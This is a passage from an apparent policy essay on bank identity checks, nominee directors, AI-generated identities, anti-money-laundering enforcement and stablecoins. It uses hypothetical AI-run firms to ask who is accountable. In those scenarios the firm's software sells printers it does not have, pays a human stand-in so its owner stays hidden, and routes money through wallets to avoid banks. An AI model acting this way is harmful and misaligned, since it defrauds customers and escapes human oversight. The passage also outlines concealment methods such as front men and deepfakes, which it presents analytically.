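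She pleaded guilty to 74 charges of making false statements about addresses in company filings. A High Court judge refused to spare her a conviction but imposed no further penalty, according to Vaughan's *From North Korean gun running to El Chapo's drugs cartel*. RNZ's *Gaps in law allow illegal arms trade* (2010) reports that Oxfam noted in October 2010 that the authorities had so far held only one person in New Zealand accountable over the shipment.

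The Taylor family owned GT Group. According to ICIJ, its founder, Geoffrey Taylor, had formed thousands of companies for clients, apparently without breaking the law. His son Ian told police that one nominee could be the director of hundreds or thousands of companies. He cited a law firm's opinion that nominees were not liable if they could show they had only followed instructions. GT Group said it had formed SP Trading for a client in Britain and did not know what the company did. By the time of Vaughan's article, New Zealand police had received more than 350 criminal enquiries from abroad about companies the family had set up, but the authorities had not charged any of the family over the registrations.

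Accounts differ on whether anyone found the person in charge. Findley and colleagues wrote in 2014 that those responsible for the arms deal were still unknown. Vaughan mentions a UN report that reportedly named a man based in Britain as the person who controlled SP Trading. If that is right, investigators had to look beyond the company's registration, which named only Zhang.

After Tormex, another GT Group company, was registered, a power of attorney transferred control of it to a Russian man, and somebody opened an account for it at a Latvian bank. About $680 million passed through the account in 2007 and 2008. When journalists found the man, who had sold his passport details, he had never heard of the company or the account.

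A bank that compared the passport with a live applicant might have caught the Tormex fraud. Zhang would have passed the same check, because she was a real person with her own documents and held the office listed for her in the register.

New Zealand later tightened its law. Since May 2015 every new company has needed a director who lives in New Zealand, or who lives in Australia and is also a director of an Australian company. Existing companies had until October of that year to comply, and the registrar removed 2,433 that had not. The reform gives investigators a director they can find in New Zealand or Australia. But Zhang already lived in Auckland, so SP Trading would have met the new requirement.

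### How common are stand-ins?

The World Bank study describes two kinds of stand-in for a company's owner. A hired nominee is a professional chosen for price and secrecy, and the client usually promises by contract to cover any losses. A front man is someone the owner trusts, often a relative or an old school friend, who claims to own the company himself. Banks cannot easily spot either, though a nominee who directs hundreds of companies leaves more of a trace in public records.

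The researchers examined 213 investigations of large-scale corruption and found 150 in which at least one company had helped hide its owner. Front men appeared in nearly half of the cases they reviewed. In 72 of the 150, a professional provider had formed a company or supplied nominees for it, and in 59 others the records did not show whether one had. The researchers could apparently rule out a professional's involvement in only the remaining 19.

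The former Chilean president Augusto Pinochet put some of the companies and accounts in his scheme in his children's names, and a lawyer controlled six more companies for him. The children and the lawyer could all have shown a bank genuine passports.

*Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group, an international network of financial intelligence units, found nominees in "a large majority" of its case studies. It singles out informal nominees, or "straw men", as a particular weakness. Its share is probably higher than the World Bank's partly because it counts both professional and informal nominees.

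Both studies started from cases of concealment, so neither can show how many companies have a stand-in or how many stand-ins serve criminals. They do show that people with something to hide often use another real person's name. A bank that checks only whether a passport is valid would miss many of these people.

### Forged and AI-generated identities

Some applicants invent a person instead of hiring one. FinCEN (2024) warned banks about deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made with AI. Since 2023, financial institutions had sent it more reports of suspected deepfakes in fraud schemes, often involving false identity documents. Some criminals had opened accounts with identities that AI had probably helped to create, and had used the accounts to receive the proceeds of other frauds.

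FinCEN did not publish a count. Its evidence comes from suspicious activity reports, which can increase because banks have started looking for fakes, and which omit any fakes that nobody notices.

FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a survey of emerging risks, covers the same threat internationally. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026) summarises its main concerns as deepfakes that defeat face and identity checks and "synthetic identities" that combine real and invented personal details. The survey covers potential as well as current risks, so it is not a measure of how often banks are fooled.

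FinCEN recommends several defences:

- checking that a customer's documents agree with one another and with the rest of the file
- asking the customer to respond live by video or audio
- requiring more than one proof of identity at login
- looking again at the original documents when an account behaves oddly

Banks often detected AI-generated documents only on this second look, according to FinCEN. By then the account was already open.

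Digital credentials may offer stronger protection. A mobile driving licence carries a digital signature from the issuing authority, which a bank can verify by computer and a forger cannot easily imitate. In September 2026 federal regulators confirmed that banks and credit unions may use such licences and other government-issued digital credentials to verify customers (Kimery, 2026, *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*). The bank still has to satisfy itself that it has the right person (McConvey, 2026, *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance*).

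If these defences work, a bank will be more certain that a document is genuine and that the applicant is its rightful holder, but it won't know any more about who controls the company. Better identity checks could increase the demand for stand-ins, because someone who can no longer pass with an invented identity may pay a real person to apply.

### Three AI-run firms

Even if a bank's identity check never mistook who an applicant was, it would give very different results for three versions of Tern Street, all run by the same AI system.

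| Who is behind the firm | Whom the check finds | Power to stop or change the firm | Legal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pritchard, openly | Pritchard | Yes, if she learns of a problem | Some, but limited liability protects her |
| Pritchard, through a paid stand-in | The stand-in | Mostly on paper | Mainly for what he signed |
| No human owner | Nobody, a former owner or a hired officer | Depends on what powers that person holds | Uncertain |

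Pritchard puts her own name on every form, then lets the software run the business and checks the balance once a month. The bank has still identified the person in charge, because she can close the account, replace the software or cut off its access.

She comes close to being an accountable human, with two reservations. If the software takes payment for printers that Tern Street does not have, she can stop it only once she finds out. And the company's creditors normally can't claim her savings, so she risks only the money she put into it. A court could hold her personally liable if she took part in a fraud or knowingly let it continue, but intent would be hard to prove if she had never heard about the fraud. A careless owner may therefore be legally safer than one who reads the software's messages every morning.

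Suppose Pritchard pays Dale Moss, a warehouse worker, $200 to appear as Tern Street's owner and manager. Moss has a genuine licence, and his face matches the photo. The perfect check confirms that he is Dale Moss, and the bank opens the account.

Moss may not realise it, but he could probably get the company's account closed, because the bank believes that he runs the company. But he has no password to the software and doesn't know what it sells. If the school complains, the authorities can find him and perhaps punish him for signing a false form, as they punished Zhang. Even so, he is not an accountable human in any useful sense. Pritchard could be, but the check has not identified her.

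Moss could still lead the police to her, but that depends on whether a human hired him. Luna, the AI agent that runs the San Francisco shop, already hires employees. If Tern Street's software had found Moss and paid him from the company's account, he might be able to name only the company.

In the last version, the firm has no human owner, because Pritchard has resigned and nobody has replaced her, as in Bayern's disputed method. So even a perfect identity check won't find one. If the firm applies honestly, the bank has to refuse it, which is the right result and doesn't take much skill at spotting forgeries.

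If Pritchard had opened the account before resigning, the bank's file would still name her, though she might no longer be able to stop the company. If the company had hired an officer to complete the form, the officer's power would depend on the contract and on access to the software. An officer who could shut the software down and had a legal duty to supervise it might well qualify as an accountable human. An officer hired only to sign would be in the same position as Moss.

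### Does it help to name anybody?

Even a front man's name can be useful to investigators. Those interviewed for the World Bank study preferred policies that push corrupt officials to use front men instead of professional providers. A front man claims to be running his own business, so he can't invoke bank secrecy or a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. One investigator said front men aren't "under a Mafia code", and in the investigators' experience they usually confess and cooperate once the police come for them.

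Knowing they will be named might also change what people do beforehand. If Moss knew that a customer could sue him, he might ask what Tern Street does, insist on being able to stop it, or refuse the $200. The law would then have created some supervision even if the bank never discovered Pritchard.

As a rough estimate, someone who lends their name to a company and faces a penalty L with probability q should want at least q × L in payment, ignoring the trouble and the shame. A $15 payment makes a $10,000 penalty worth risking only if the chance of it is below 0.15%. If enforcement raised that chance to 5%, the price would rise to $500 per company, and names for 79 companies would cost $39,500 instead of less than $1,200.

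An increase like that could ruin a business that sells anonymous companies cheaply and in bulk, but it would hardly matter to someone shipping weapons, which were worth an estimated $18 million in the SP Trading case. The calculation also assumes that the person lending the name understands the risk, because a penalty can't deter people who have never heard of it. Zhang evidently didn't understand the risk.

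The argument also has a legal gap, because a name on a bank form doesn't by itself make anyone liable for what the company does. A customer who sued Moss would have to show that he had done something wrong or failed in a legal duty. GT Group's lawyers thought following instructions was a defence. Even if the customer won, a warehouse worker might have little money to pay damages.

The threat of a lawsuit also can't make someone supervise software they have no access to. Pritchard, as the candid owner, can look at what the software is doing, so greater liability would give her a reason to look. Moss can't see its orders or switch it off. He can only refuse the job, call the bank or talk to the police.

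Naming someone helps mainly because it gives investigators a place to start. It would produce real supervision only if the law attached duties to that role and the person had the means to carry them out, neither of which banks' current forms require.

### Identifying the AI agent

Some researchers want to identify the software as well as the company, an approach sometimes called "know your agent". In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose that a user whose identity has been verified should give an AI agent a digital credential showing whom the agent acts for and what it may do. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues discuss tying an agent's identity to a person or company that others can hold responsible.

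With such a credential, a school that receives an email from Tern Street's software could check that the agent acts for the company and has permission to sell printers. But if the credential leads only to Tern Street Supplies LLC, the school still doesn't know who controls the company. If it leads to Moss, a school that relies on it makes the same mistake as the bank.

The power to withdraw a credential may be the more promising feature. A bank could require that the software's payments stop whenever the named person withdraws the credential, and could ask that person to demonstrate this before the account opens. Pritchard could still hire Moss, but she would have to give him the ability to stop the payments.

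## Do penalties and exclusion make the checks hold?

A stand-in like Dale Moss can get Tern Street past the opening check, but the bank can still watch the company's payments and close its account. Whether banks do this depends partly on what they stand to lose if they don't. Fines have been large but slow to arrive. Losing access to dollars has been the fastest sanction, but it works only on businesses that need banks.

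### After the account opens

*Follow the Money* (Rust, 2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, explains that American banks must understand what a customer's account is for and monitor whether its use fits that purpose. In practice, software compares payments with set patterns, such as a run of cash deposits just under $10,000, and sends the matches to an analyst. A bank that suspects a crime must file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, usually within 30 days, and may not tell the customer. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not.

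After a bank files a report, whether to close the account is mostly its own decision, though the police sometimes ask it to leave the account open so that they can trace the money. Banks also set their own tolerance for risk, and Rust points out that some therefore reject risky customers while others "lean into risk".

Suppose Tern Street's software starts selling printers it doesn't have. Customers complain, refunds pile up, and money leaves the account on the day it arrives. The bank could notice this without knowing that software runs the company or that Moss is a stand-in, and closing the account would stop most of the sales. Unlike the check made when the account was opened, neither step depends on having the right name. But neither would lead anyone to Joan Pritchard, and if she owned 30 companies, she would still have the accounts of the other 29.

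Monitoring also misses a great deal. According to Rust, FinCEN estimated that reports of elder financial exploitation in 2017 covered less than 2% of actual incidents. In a later 12-month period, two banks filed a third of all such reports. Such fraud is unusually hard to spot because victims often send the money themselves, but the difference between banks suggests that many could report more.

### Danske Bank in Estonia

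In 2007 Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought a Finnish bank with an Estonian subsidiary. The subsidiary, which later became a Danske branch, had a profitable business serving foreign customers, mainly from Russia, Britain and the British Virgin Islands. About 10,000 of these customers moved roughly €200 billion through it between 2007 and 2015, more than nine times Estonia's annual GDP, according to Global Witness.

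Most public information about the branch comes from Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which Danske commissioned. Because the law firm also advised Danske on other matters, it did not call its investigation impartial.

The branch classed these customers as high-risk but often did not know who owned them. It did not screen incoming payments against sanctions lists, and it left monitoring to account managers with too many customers to do it properly. In February 2014 an employee told three auditors that the branch left some owners unidentified because their names could cause trouble if the Russian authorities asked for information.

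These customers made up 2–4% of the branch's clientele, but in 2013 they generated 99% of its profit before credit losses. Headquarters in Copenhagen could see little of what the customers did, because the branch ran its own computer system and kept many records in Estonian or Russian. In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move the branch to the group's system because it considered the move too expensive.

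Several people and institutions raised the alarm, including a correspondent bank, meaning a bank that handles payments for another bank.

| Date | Who raised the alarm | What Danske did |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The Estonian regulator and Russia's central bank | Continued the business |
| Mid-2013 | A correspondent bank for dollars, which ended the relationship | Began a review that it never properly completed, and apparently found another correspondent |
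| December 2013 | An employee of the branch | Confirmed some of the allegations but did not investigate them fully |
| April 2014 | An outside consultancy, which found 17 serious control failures | Reviewed its corporate customers, but not thoroughly enough |
| December 2014 | The Estonian regulator, in a second critical inspection | Still planned in early 2015 to keep most of the customers |
| 2015 | The remaining dollar correspondent, which also left | Closed nearly all the accounts by the end of the year |

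Global Witness says the correspondent bank that left in 2013 was JP Morgan. The employee's first report was about a customer that had filed false accounts at Companies House. According to the employee, a colleague at the branch then helped the customer replace them with accounts that were equally false.

The branch had sent the authorities suspicious-activity reports on 653 of the 10,000 customers. By September 2018 investigators had examined about 6,200 of the customers, starting with those that showed the most warning signs, and judged the vast majority suspicious. The branch had clearly reported far too few, although a suspicious customer is not necessarily a criminal and Bruun & Hjejle do not estimate how much of the €200 billion was illicit.

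Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022 to fraud, not money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, Danske had lied to American banks about the branch's customers and controls to keep its dollar accounts, through which it processed $160 billion. The American banks had asked the right questions and received false answers, much as a bank does when Moss says he runs Tern Street.

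Danske agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with a credit of about $850 million for payments to other authorities. Its chief executive had already lost his job, and in 2019 the bank left Russia and the Baltic countries, as Retail Banker International reports. The branch's gross income from non-resident customers had been about 1.5 billion Danish kroner, or very roughly $230 million. The forfeiture was about nine times that income, but it came 15 years after the first warnings. A bank that put its chance of such a penalty below one in nine could still have expected to profit, and the managers who benefit may be gone before the penalty is imposed.

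### TD Bank

TD Bank's case, settled in October 2024, was mainly a failure to monitor transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024 the bank did not monitor 92% of its American transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). It left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, which carries most American payrolls and bills. It added no new monitoring patterns between 2014 and late 2022. Regulators and TD's own auditors repeatedly complained, but senior executives insisted that the budget not grow each year.

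Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. The largest, which processed $470 million, deposited cash in accounts held in nominees' names. To keep the deposits going, it gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about 12 cents per $1,000 processed. In the second, a jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell companies' accounts before TD reported it. In the third, five bank employees supplied dozens of cash cards that the launderers used in Colombia.

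Some TD staff understood what was going on. One manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL," according to Fortune (2024). Customers also moved more than $5 billion through accounts that TD had already decided to close. An AI-run firm with one of those accounts could have kept trading after that decision.

TD had to pay about $3.1 billion in penalties, including $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, and accept an outside monitor for three years. Its national regulator also capped the assets of its American business, a rare step that *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges* describes as typically reserved for severe cases. Unlike a one-off fine, the cap limits the bank's new business for as long as it lasts.

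In July 2026 a court also sentenced two former mid-level TD employees to prison over a scheme that moved nearly half a billion dollars (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). In August TD reported fast-growing American profits and repeated its plan to open 100 branches in the US (Place, 2026, *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*). It was still repairing its controls in December (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank*). The penalties evidently made TD spend money on compliance, but nobody outside the bank can yet tell how many more launderers it catches as a result.

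### Does enforcement stop the money or move it?

After Danske dropped its foreign customers, total foreign deposits in Estonian banks barely changed at first, according to Bruun & Hjejle. They then halved, from €2.4 billion at the end of 2015 to €1.2 billion two years later, so the pressure seems to have reached other banks eventually. The figures don't show where the money went.

A country-level study supports the same conclusion. In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined SWIFT payment records and found that countries on the FATF's grey list, a public list of places with weak controls, received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The listing evidently affected how other countries' banks behaved, but payment counts don't show how much of the drop came from criminals giving up and how much from honest customers who could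 no longer get paid.

Estimates suggest that the whole system stops very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, put final confiscations at about 1.1% of criminal profits for 2010–14. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, argued in 2020 that the rules cost banks and businesses more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

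These percentages are less reliable than they look. Nobody knows how much criminals earn, so the denominator is a guess based on other guesses. The numerator includes property that the police would have found without help from banks, and leaves out crimes that people never attempted because they couldn't have banked the proceeds. The true seizure rate could be several times higher and still be small, but seizures are a poor measure of deterrence.

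They are an even poorer measure for AI-run firms. If a bank closes Tern Street's account after the first complaints, it may prevent most of the harm without seizing anything.

### Losing access to dollars

Danske's branch closed its accounts only after it lost its last dollar correspondent. A foreign bank usually can't move dollars on its own, so it keeps an account at an American bank, its correspondent. When a customer of the foreign bank pays a supplier in dollars, the American bank deducts the amount from that account and passes it on. Without a correspondent, a bank has little to offer customers who trade in dollars.

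Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the US Treasury use this dependence. If it finds a foreign bank to be of "primary money laundering concern", it can forbid American banks to hold correspondent accounts for that bank. On 13 February 2018, Treasury proposed such a ban for ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank. Depositors withdrew their money and the bank ran short of dollars. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2024) recounts that the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail within about ten days. Treasury never completed the ban, and FinCEN withdrew the proposal in 2024, when ABLV was well into liquidation.

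Latvia's own regulator had typically fined banks one or two million euros, and never more than three million, which was too little to deter very profitable banks, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Latvian Banking*. Ten weeks after the American announcement, parliament banned banks from holding accounts for shell companies, which the German Marshall Fund calls the first such ban in the world. Foreign deposits fell from €8.1 billion in 2017 to €3.5 billion in June 2019, according to The Baltic Times' *Latvian government reports major effort to slash shell companies*.

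The American action was only partly responsible. Dollar payments through Latvian banks had already fallen from $269 billion in 2014 to about $100 billion in 2017, as American banks closed correspondent accounts and some business switched to euros. Treasury had also used section 311 against two smaller Latvian banks in 2005, yet foreign deposits grew quickly from 2011 to 2015. By 2018 Latvia's government had other reasons to act, because it was more worried about Russia and the country was undergoing an international evaluation. Some of the money moved to banks in other countries. A senior Latvian regulator named Russia, Switzerland and Germany as the main destinations for hundreds of millions of euros that left that spring.

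The shell-company ban could also miss the companies it is meant to stop. It covers companies that can't document real economic activity, have no premises in their home country or come from a country that doesn't require annual accounts. The German Marshall Fund expected skilled launderers to produce the paperwork and honest holding companies to admit to being shells. Tern Street would probably pass if it had an office, because it sells real printers.

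The United States still uses the threat of exclusion, now mostly for foreign policy. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* announces sanctions on a bank that gave Iran access to international banking. In October 2026 Treasury warned other foreign banks that they could lose access to American banking without notice if they dealt with Iran, according to Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026).

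A similar threat could make foreign banks ask who can stop an AI-run firm, but only if the American government cared about the answer. Section 311 applies only to banks and countries abroad, so it could not be used against the Delaware and Nevada providers that performed so badly in the email experiments.

### Refusing everyone

The threat of penalties can also make banks too cautious. "De-risking" means dropping a whole class of customers because it costs too much to tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. Merchants Bank of California by most accounts handled more than half of the money sent from the United States to Somalia until February 2015, when it closed the accounts of the companies that sent it. Most of those companies' customers were supporting relatives. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a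 fifth between 2011 and 2018, though low profits explain some of the decline.

Suppose an AI-run firm's account earns a bank $300 a year, and one such firm in 1,000 will cost it $500,000 in investigations and fines. The average cost is $500 per firm, so the bank loses an average of $200 on each and does best to refuse them all, including the 999 in 1,000 that are honest. If a $100 review caught nine out of ten of the bad firms, the expected cost, including the review, would fall to $150 and the bank would earn $150 per account. Heavier penalties therefore lead banks to refuse these firms unless there is a cheap way to check them.

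Banks could easily refuse lawful AI-run firms. The firms are new, many will be small, and banks have little experience of what their normal payments look like. An executive order of August 2025 tells American regulators to act against banks that turn away lawful businesses for political reasons, but a bank can presumably still refuse a customer it finds too expensive to check. If banks did refuse these firms, owners would have more reason to avoid disclosing that software runs them, which would leave banks knowing less than before, or to look for a way to manage without a bank.

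### Wallets and stablecoins

Cryptocurrency offers a partial way around identity checks. In the United States, the EU and most other large economies, an exchange that holds or transfers coins for customers must identify those customers. But a person can also keep coins in a self-held wallet, which is essentially a secret key that authorises payments, and software can do so just as easily. To pay someone, the holder signs an instruction with the key, without giving a name, and a network of computers records the amount and both wallets' addresses on a public ledger.

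Most coins fluctuate too much in value for everyday business. Stablecoins avoid this by tracking a currency, usually the dollar, and their issuers hold reserves to back them. The issuer identifies customers who buy coins from it directly or redeem them, but generally not people who receive coins from another wallet. By June 2025 the FATF was reporting that stablecoins were involved in most illicit activity recorded on public ledgers.

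| Rule-maker | Recent change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The GENIUS Act of July 2025 puts stablecoin issuers under the Bank Secrecy Act and requires them to be able to freeze coins. It takes effect by 18 January 2027. | Identity checks on people who pass coins between their own wallets |
| European Union | Since 30 December 2024, names must accompany transfers between service providers. Above €1,000, a provider must check that its customer controls any self-held wallet the customer claims. From July 2027, providers may not offer anonymous accounts. | Transfers in which no provider takes part |
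| FATF | In June 2025 it revised the standard for the details that must travel with cross-border payments, for use by the end of 2030. | The same transfers, since its duties fall on providers |

The new rules tighten checks where coins are exchanged for ordinary money, but issuers can also freeze coins beyond those points. The large issuers already do so at the request of the police, and they don't need to know who holds the wallet. For an AI-run firm, a freeze would work much like losing a bank account, since it would stop the money without identifying anyone. The firm could reduce the danger by spreading its coins over many wallets or using coins with no issuer, but it would then face more risk and have fewer places to spend them.

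### Running a firm without a bank

How far a firm could get without a bank depends mostly on what it sells and to whom. A program that sells software or data to other crypto holders might never deal with a bank, because it could collect payment in stablecoins and spend them on computing power from suppliers who accept them.

Tern Street would have much more trouble. A school pays its suppliers from a bank account and is unlikely to buy stablecoins to get forty printers. A wholesaler or landlord may accept them, but each refusal would narrow the company's choices. American wage rules require employers to pay at least the minimum wage in cash or something readily exchangeable for it at face value, such as a cheque, so paying staff only in stablecoins would be legally risky. Federal taxes are due in dollars. A payment company could convert the coins, but it would normally have to identify its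 customer first.

Tern Street could also pay somebody with a bank account to handle the dollars. Moss could collect the school's $6,000, keep a fee and send on the rest as stablecoins. His bank might notice that a warehouse worker had started receiving payments from schools. If he did this regularly as a business, American law would probably require him to register as a money transmitter and identify his own customers.
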